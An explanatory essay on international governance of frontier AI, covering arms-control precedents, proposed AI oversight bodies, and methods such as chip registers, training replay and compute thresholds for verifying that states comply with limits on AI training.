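Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because spies could see a battleship under construction, whereas a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. This is convincing for the number of ships but less so for their size, which was much harder for foreign governments to check. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite historians who found that Japan broke the naval rules systematically and that the United States missed most of the violations. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit.

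### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors never raise false alarms. They say that a modest number wouldn't change their results, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway. That could be a serious problem for AI, since a large civilian training run may look much like a forbidden one.

The bargaining model also assumes that everyone learns at once when a state has successfully armed, because the state gains bargaining power by showing its strength. But a government with an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws might gain more by keeping it secret. The bargaining model also leaves out the option of restricting civilian activity to make military activity easier to spot. Between the world wars, governments could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, but the economic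 cost would have been far too high. A ban on all very large computing clusters would have the same problem.

Domestic politics plays a small role in this account. Coe and Vaynman think hawks can block deals mainly because safe inspections are too weak to satisfy them. Vaynman's 2026 book gives politics a larger role, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*: leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible and affect how much verification they contain.

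Daley describes how domestic politics and the fear of spying can reinforce each other in an AI deal. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the deal then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because a rival may use future AI to extract secrets from inspection data that looked harmless when it was collected. In the worked example, the leakage cost would rise after the state had handed over its records.

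### Five things a bargain can do to a body

Deals between powerful governments have affected the older bodies in very different ways:

- The powers can write a body's mandate, as the American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the IAEA.
- They can hand over their own arrangements, as the United States did when it transferred its bilateral nuclear inspections to the IAEA.
- They can bypass a standing body, as they did in the 1972 missile agreements, which relied on satellites and a two-country commission.
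- They can make a body's work hostage to other disputes, as happened when the IAEA lost its extra access in Iran after the United States left the 2015 deal.
- They can let a body die with its treaty, as the US–Soviet commission did in 2002.

The IAEA gained work when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted other countries inspected. They checked each other's missiles with their own satellites and, later, their own inspectors. This precedent is discouraging for an AI body that would need to inspect American and Chinese laboratories. If those two governments ever agree to monitor each other, they will probably do it themselves. Their new incident channel is already outside the UN.

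A standing body loses less of its work in a dispute if it has its own legal basis. When Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections in 2021, the IAEA could still carry out ordinary ones under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US–Soviet commission, by contrast, had no work apart from the agreements it served.

Other countries can also lose from a bilateral bargain. In trade, a concession that one government wins can lose value when its partner later offers another government a better one. *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT / WTO* (Staiger, 2004) finds that the rules of reciprocity and non-discrimination protect governments outside such talks. Non-discrimination extends a tariff cut offered to one member to all members. An AI body could similarly require two members that warn each other of an incident to warn any other member it affects. Enforcing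 this would be harder than in trade, where a large country that breaks the rules puts its own exports at risk.

### How an existing body can make a deal cheaper

An existing body can also save two powers the work of setting up a new one. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, point out that the United States and Russia already had a dedicated channel for arms control notifications, while the United States and China would have to create one. They also propose that Washington and Beijing jointly stop producing material for nuclear weapons, with China placing any new plutonium or highly enriched uranium it makes for civilian use under IAEA safeguards. The two governments could then use an existing inspectorate and its established ways of measuring plutonium instead of negotiating new ones.

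This was only a proposal, and Acton and colleagues considered China the most sceptical of arms control among the three nuclear powers. Lower costs do little to persuade a government that sees no benefit in the deal.

Shared methods can also reduce how much inspectors need to see. If both powers already accept a test, its error rate and the records it requires, neither has to ask for extra data just to settle an argument about measurement. Daley therefore wants joint technical work on AI monitoring to begin before governments commit to treaty positions, as the Geneva seismologists' work did. That work took two decades, which he thinks would be far too long for AI. He suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

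### Treaties that ask for little

Two powers may find a deal easy to reach because it changes little. In a 1996 article, Downs and colleagues argued that compliance with treaties is high mainly because governments choose treaties that ask for only modest changes. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties without the threat of punishment. Those scholars blamed most violations on vague texts, limited government capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody could control, and they recommended consultation, technical help and openness.

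One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. On this measure, the missile agreements of the 1970s were shallow. The 1972 agreement froze American land-based launchers at their existing number when the United States was not building any more, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

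Deeper agreements need stronger punishment because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A promise to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a country that cheats loses the benefits of the deal for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but trade history fits the pattern. As governments agreed to larger concessions in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for the losing side in a dispute to block retaliation.

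Some arms treaties required more of both powers. The 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty abolished a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep cooperation because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. Their doubt seems more reasonable for the 1991 treaty than for the 1987 one.

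They also credit the Montreal Protocol with less than most people do. Most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified the protocol, and one study they cite concludes that polluters were already willing to make them. But that study dates from 1994, before industrial countries had fully phased out CFCs.

Their evidence on oil tankers is the most useful for a technical body. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast-water tanks, which inspectors could check in port. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the equipment was expensive and took up cargo space. A port could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule worked because inspectors could easily see whether a ship complied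 and port authorities could impose a serious penalty on the spot.

The US–China incident channel is shallow by this definition, because a government might well choose to warn its rival of some accidents without any agreement. Prompt warnings would still be valuable. But a good record of sending them would not be evidence that either government would comply with a limit on training, where it would have much more to gain by cheating.

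### Which countries should go first

People who want the United States and China to start can point out that the laboratories are in those two countries. A bilateral deal can also be tailored to both sides' needs. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that a multilateral agreement wastes incentives by offering every state the same terms, however hard or easy it is for each to comply. Bilateral deals avoid this, but covering many countries requires many deals. Daley acknowledges that an American–Chinese agreement on large training runs would still need help from other countries that host advanced chips and cloud services. Those countries might be asked to accept a text they had no part in writing.

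A second proposal is to begin with a coalition of willing states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders can get deeper cooperation by admitting members in sequence, according to their preferences. They test the argument on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. In their 1996 article, they suggested that states might be able to set and enforce a higher standard if they excluded those likely to break the rules often. They did not know whether governments have to choose between a demanding agreement and a large membership.

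In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can start small and grow over time. But politics may decide who joins. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, the author's summary of a book on membership of international organisations, concludes that alignment with powerful states predicts admission better than economic policy or quality of government. A coalition of American allies might therefore have trouble admitting China even if China met its technical requirements.

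The coalition approach also has a problem with frontier AI because most of the governments that signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal have no leading laboratory. They could agree on strict limits among themselves, but the limits would affect almost nobody. In an environmental agreement, the keenest members usually have some pollution of their own to cut.

Supporters of a universal body can cite *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004). Gilligan shows that many kinds of agreement involve no trade-off between breadth and depth as long as members can set their policies at different levels. The trade-off comes from assuming that all members must set them at the same level. He also notes that some major institutions began with a broad membership. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with thirty-nine members, and its founders didn't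 seem concerned about excluding countries less committed to stable exchange rates.

The statistical evidence for a tradeoff between broad membership and deep cooperation is mixed. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, find that the world trade system became less effective at promoting trade between members as its membership grew. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallower trade agreements at first but that this should not apply to follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea too simple because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others.

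Gilligan's condition separates the possible jobs of an AI body. Members can report incidents or share test methods in different amounts, and a small contribution from Kenya doesn't make Britain's less useful, so a universal body could start with these jobs. But the countries with the most computing power would have to accept nearly the same limit on dangerous training, because otherwise a developer could move its work to the country with the weakest rule and then copy the finished model anywhere. Those countries would therefore need to be in the deal early.

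### Is there anything to bargain over?

Some people think that all three approaches are pointless because the United States and China want incompatible things. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to use an agreement to slow its competitors while it cheats. They argue that American courts and regulators would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced them in China. They add that inspectors would have little to look at, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of the article. They want the United States and its allies to restrict Chinese access to chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people.

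A longer paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, extends this distrust to arms control in general. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray's argument that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider essential, and it criticizes Washington for overlooking violations to keep negotiations alive. The US–Soviet commission's record in the 1970s counts against that criticism, since American delegates raised suspected violations and the activities mostly stopped.

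Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspecting models is strong, but it is a weaker objection to monitoring large computing clusters. Their own policy depends on tracking advanced chips, and they admit that smugglers and cloud customers get around the present controls. Smugglers and cloud customers would also get around an agreement that required governments to declare their chips. The sceptics are right that such an agreement would be harder to enforce than export controls, because it would require access inside China.

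Daley answers that rivals may want warning even if neither will accept a cap. Each government would declare very large training runs in advance and let the other check the declarations, and both could keep developing AI. This would make sense if neither expected a small lead to become permanent and both feared that a surprise would force them into an expensive emergency response. A government that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to give warning, though the rival that was behind would welcome the arrangement.

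Dodge and Hochberg, who are among the sceptics, think China wants regulation because it is behind, and Daley would also expect the weaker side to want it. Daley and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether the leader has anything to gain, which depends on how long a lead in AI lasts, and nobody knows that. In September 2026 the United States, which leads in AI, proposed an incident alert system. This is some evidence that even a leader wants warning of accidents, but neither government has publicly offered to declare its training runs.

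## Designs for a narrow AI commission and what it could check

Researchers have proposed technical bodies for frontier AI that range from a panel of scientists to an office that could stop a training run. Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in 2023. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science for governments, much as the UN panel now does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers models and computing power.

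Ho and colleagues had doubts about all four. The Collaborative could reward countries for accepting oversight, but it could also spread dangerous technology. The AI Safety Project might take safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the models. The commission would have little research to assess, so they suggested that it hold conferences, publish research agendas and agree on a common vocabulary. They also doubted that a commission with broad political membership could reach scientific agreement, and thought a less formal panel might keep up with the field better.

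### Four bodies with more to do

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would pass if its own oversight met international standards. To enforce the standards, the paper suggests that states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. The idea comes partly from the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, according to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

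Governments would probably welcome certification because it leaves the sensitive work to national regulators. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the regulator behind it, and customs officers would struggle to tell whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design a car. Few countries seem likely to ban American or Chinese goods on this body's advice.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the national testing institutes real authority. The institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings. If they judged a model too dangerous, governments would have to make the developer pause. An institute might get this access only to models developed in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one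 another's results. That would require much more trust than their joint exercises have required so far.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, has drafted the strictest agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and monitor these runs. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist.

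Daley sketches a much milder design. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare declared training runs with those records and with chip inventories. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask to visit the site under agreed limits.

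| Body | Task | Members | Who decides | Strongest power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the science | Broad, with mostly scientists in working groups | Experts, perhaps with line-by-line approval by governments | Publish findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Write standards, perhaps monitor them | Everyone, or frontier states first | Left open | Certify countries, so that others can restrict imports |
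| International AI Organization | Certify national oversight | States or a non-governmental group | The organisation on certificates, states on import bans | Withhold a certificate |
| Network of testing institutes | Audit models above a threshold | Treaty members, including the US and China | The institutes, with no stated voting rule | Order a pause that governments enforce |
| Coalition Technical Body | Track chips and monitor training | Any state, under a council that starts with the US and China | The council by consensus, with a veto for each member | Refuse or pause a training run |
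| Joint secretariat | Compare declarations with records | The US and China, in Daley's example | Both governments | Request access to a site |

The Coalition Technical Body would have broad powers on paper, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The council, which works by consensus, also has to approve challenge inspections, which inspectors make when they suspect a violation. A government under suspicion could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own data centre. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, which would reduce the damage from a blocked inspection. The IAEA's Board, where no member has a veto, can at least find a powerful member's ally in violation.

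### Checking chip inventories

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two problems. Inspectors have to establish that the computing a developer declared was what the developer claimed, and that nobody is hiding other computing. A chip inventory helps with the second problem, because inspectors can only account for the use of chips they know about.

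The evidence is a register of chips, backed by sales records, customs data and visits to data centres. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would then have governments update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could conclude from this evidence that the declared chips were at their registered locations. A government could evade the check by smuggling chips, hiding old stock or scattering chips in small groups.

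Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling chips by how ready the methods are to use. He relies on published research and did not test the devices. He considers site inspections and the analysis of trade data ready now, but thinks a chip register still needs some engineering work. Fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant generations of chips in 2023, so officials could start tracking new chips at those factories, though chips already sold are harder to find.

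Software could also check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could detect a registered chip that had left the country, but it could not locate a chip that never replied.

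### Checking declared training runs

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, for billing. An inspector could compare these records with a developer's declaration to check whether a training run was about as large as claimed. Ansari rates the records as ready to use, though they don't cover companies that own their data centres. A developer could also divide a run among several providers so that none of them saw all of it, or disguise training as other work.

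Software can recognise AI training from its use of power, chips and networks, and was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests on ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, many alarms could be false if few of the jobs screened are training runs. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 large computing jobs, 50 of which are training runs, and the software gets 5 per cent of each group wrong. It will flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half of the alarms will be false. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

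In a stronger check, the inspector repeats part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between one copy and the next. The inspector picks a few of these stretches at random, reruns the training from the earlier copy on the recorded data, and checks that it produces the later one. Power sensors could then show whether the declared runs account for all the computing the data centre did, much like stocktaking at a plutonium plant. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit such sensors to existing data centres, but they list unsolved problems, including code and data designed by a developer to defeat the check. Ansari also puts this replay method at the research stage.

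Meters inside the chips would give more direct evidence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to debug software, and they can be tampered with through their software interface. Ansari reports an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic, finding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and analyse the evidence confidentially in a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Fitting devices to existing data centres can be quicker than replacing the chips inside them, which partly explains the difference between the two timetables, although someone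 has to build and test the devices first.

There may not be enough people to develop verification methods soon. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as tiny and short of money and talent, with almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties. Yet *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification methods as particularly suitable for joint research.

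### Checking incident reports and test results

A body could start receiving incident reports without any new technology. It would rely on accounts from developers and victims, supported by computer logs. If the accounts and logs agreed, the body could conclude that an incident had happened and perhaps identify the model involved. It couldn't conclude from a month without reports that nothing had gone wrong, because a company might not notice an incident or might conceal it.

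Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm and to give ordinary citizens a way to report it too. Reports from outside a company make concealment riskier, as do whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing among the methods that are nearly ready to use. Its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. A violation that requires hundreds of engineers is much harder to conceal than one that requires six.

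Test results need more checking. The evidence is the model, questions, answers and settings, and the conclusion is that the model can do at least what it did in the test, under those conditions. A developer could evade the test by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. A friendly testing institute could also put little effort into the test.

Security features in some chips can certify which software ran on them, so they might show that the model in use is the one that was tested. Ansari says these features did not yet work across the many chips a frontier run uses, and that this kind of verification was still at the research stage. An institute can test a submitted model today, but it has to rely on the developer's word or a national regulator for what happens to the model afterwards.

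Governments may not know what to do even with an honest test result. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a hypothetical controlled trial with non-experts. Such a trial would be more convincing than a quiz, but slow and expensive to run for every new model.

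### How a compute threshold decays

Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer has 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer gets 40 per cent of their full speed.

Together, the chips perform 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. A run of this size needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so it is reasonable to monitor.

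Developers then find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continues, the same ability becomes much easier to reach:

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 96-day run | Time on the original 30,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 96 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 32 days |
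| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 11 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 3.6 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | 9.5 hours |

After two years, a developer can reach the original ability with a ninth of the computation and without declaring anything. The methods in Baker and colleagues' paper are meant to catch training runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so by the third year the run would be falling below that scale. Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

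Lowering the threshold is one response, but some experts want to raise it. The largest training runs have been doubling in size about every six months, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models. Ansari cites researchers who would raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations for this reason. Experts can agree on both trends and still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold, because some worry more about missing a dangerous model and others about burdening harmless ones.

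The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Some of this gap is due to different rules for what happens above the threshold, but much of it is due to different views of how much risk is acceptable.

Revising the threshold also helps some countries more than others. China has less computing power than the United States, so its laboratories have more reason to rely on efficient methods. Chinese officials might see each reduction as an attempt to catch their laboratories, and American officials might see a refusal to lower the threshold as an attempt to keep a loophole. A technical panel could tell both governments how fast efficiency was improving, but not whose developers should bear the burden.

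The designs differ on who could change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let the testing institutes revise it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it unanimously. Thirty days is enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but if the council then disagreed, the old threshold would return, and the government that benefited from it would only have to wait. An adjustment rule like the ozone treaty's would avoid this, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them.

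No threshold for training computation can cover every gain in capability. A model can become more capable by spending more computation on each answer, or through additional training, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of older models. Daley treats training computation as a temporary warning sign that governments will eventually have to replace.

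### Separating the evidence from the secrets

The records that show how large a training run was could also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do military work. Daley therefore requires what he calls filterability. Inspectors must be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, not just promise to ignore the rest, and the inspected country must be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on.

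In the example, the secretariat only needs to know whether the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A sealed device that both governments trusted could count the operations and report yes or no. One answer reveals very little, but if inspectors could choose a new limit each time, ten questions that each halved the remaining range would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. The agreement would therefore have to limit the questions inspectors could ask as well as the answers the device could give.

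Regular answers about many runs could also reveal how often a laboratory experiments. Analysts could combine these answers with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use to estimate when the laboratory's next model would be ready. Daley wants the technical body to test for this kind of leakage before an agreement depends on it.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting far more information. Before each monitored run, governments would give the Coalition Technical Body access to all the code and data for it. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the site would log who looked at what. But the technical body would share information about the runs with the United States and China. This access would provide excellent evidence of compliance, but both countries seem very unlikely to accept it for a military model.

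Filterability is still mostly an aim. Daley points to research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. The jointly checked data centre in the Oxford report could keep raw records away from inspectors, but a developer would first have to move its secrets there safely, which Cankaya calls a key difficulty. An agreement also cannot control what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

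Governments also need to know how easily someone could cheat, without publishing instructions for doing it. Daley suggests a panel of experts with security clearances who would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, keep the methods secret and publish their conclusions with a range of uncertainty. This might stop opponents from inventing a new technical doubt whenever a deal was close. The panel would fail if either government distrusted it.

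### Norms or technical work?

Hausenloy and Dennis would limit the UN to building norms because companies hold the technical expertise. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a related argument that talks between the two countries should aim for a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal, and should leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

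Most designers answer the objection about the UN by saying that their body need not belong to it. Trager and colleagues would allow an independent organisation and leave regulation to governments. Scholefield and colleagues would use the testing institutes, some of which now have experience with unreleased models. Daley's secretariat would answer to the two governments involved. These designs don't give public bodies as much expertise as the laboratories have, but they make a UN office's lack of expertise less important.

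The designers insist that norms are not enough. Scholefield and colleagues argue that with norms alone, competition will lead countries to neglect safety. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and a shared principle would not reassure either. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange would be much easier to start and could produce methods that a later secretariat needed, but it would give neither government any evidence about what the other had left out.

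### Can inspectors count AI?

The other common objection is that AI is software, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. Ansari discusses a strong version from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who thinks controlling AI computation would mean controlling distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Researchers don't know whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

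Daley replies that his secretariat would watch for a large industrial project that uses many chips and a lot of power, rather than try to count AI. It would give the other government some warning before the model was finished. If the secretariat discovered a forbidden training run only after the developer had copied the model, it would be too late to stop anything. Daley also wants penalties agreed in advance, such as tougher inspections or a suspension of market access.

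Baker and colleagues reply that no single method has to be perfect. They describe six largely independent kinds of evidence, from features inside chips to interviews with staff, and anyone cheating would have to defeat every kind in use. Ansari likewise thinks chip security only needs to ensure that tampering leaves traces. A government could alter a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. He worries more about a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing, which could affect every chip in a production run.

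These replies are convincing for very large training runs over the next few years, but they become weaker as efficiency improves. If secure meters took five and a half years to become common, the run in the example would by then need only about 70 chips for 96 days. The meters could still monitor the largest runs of that time, but many more developers would be able to build models with the ability that first worried governments.

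Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into more efficient methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That might keep a threshold useful for longer, but a body that supervised researchers would no longer have a narrow job.
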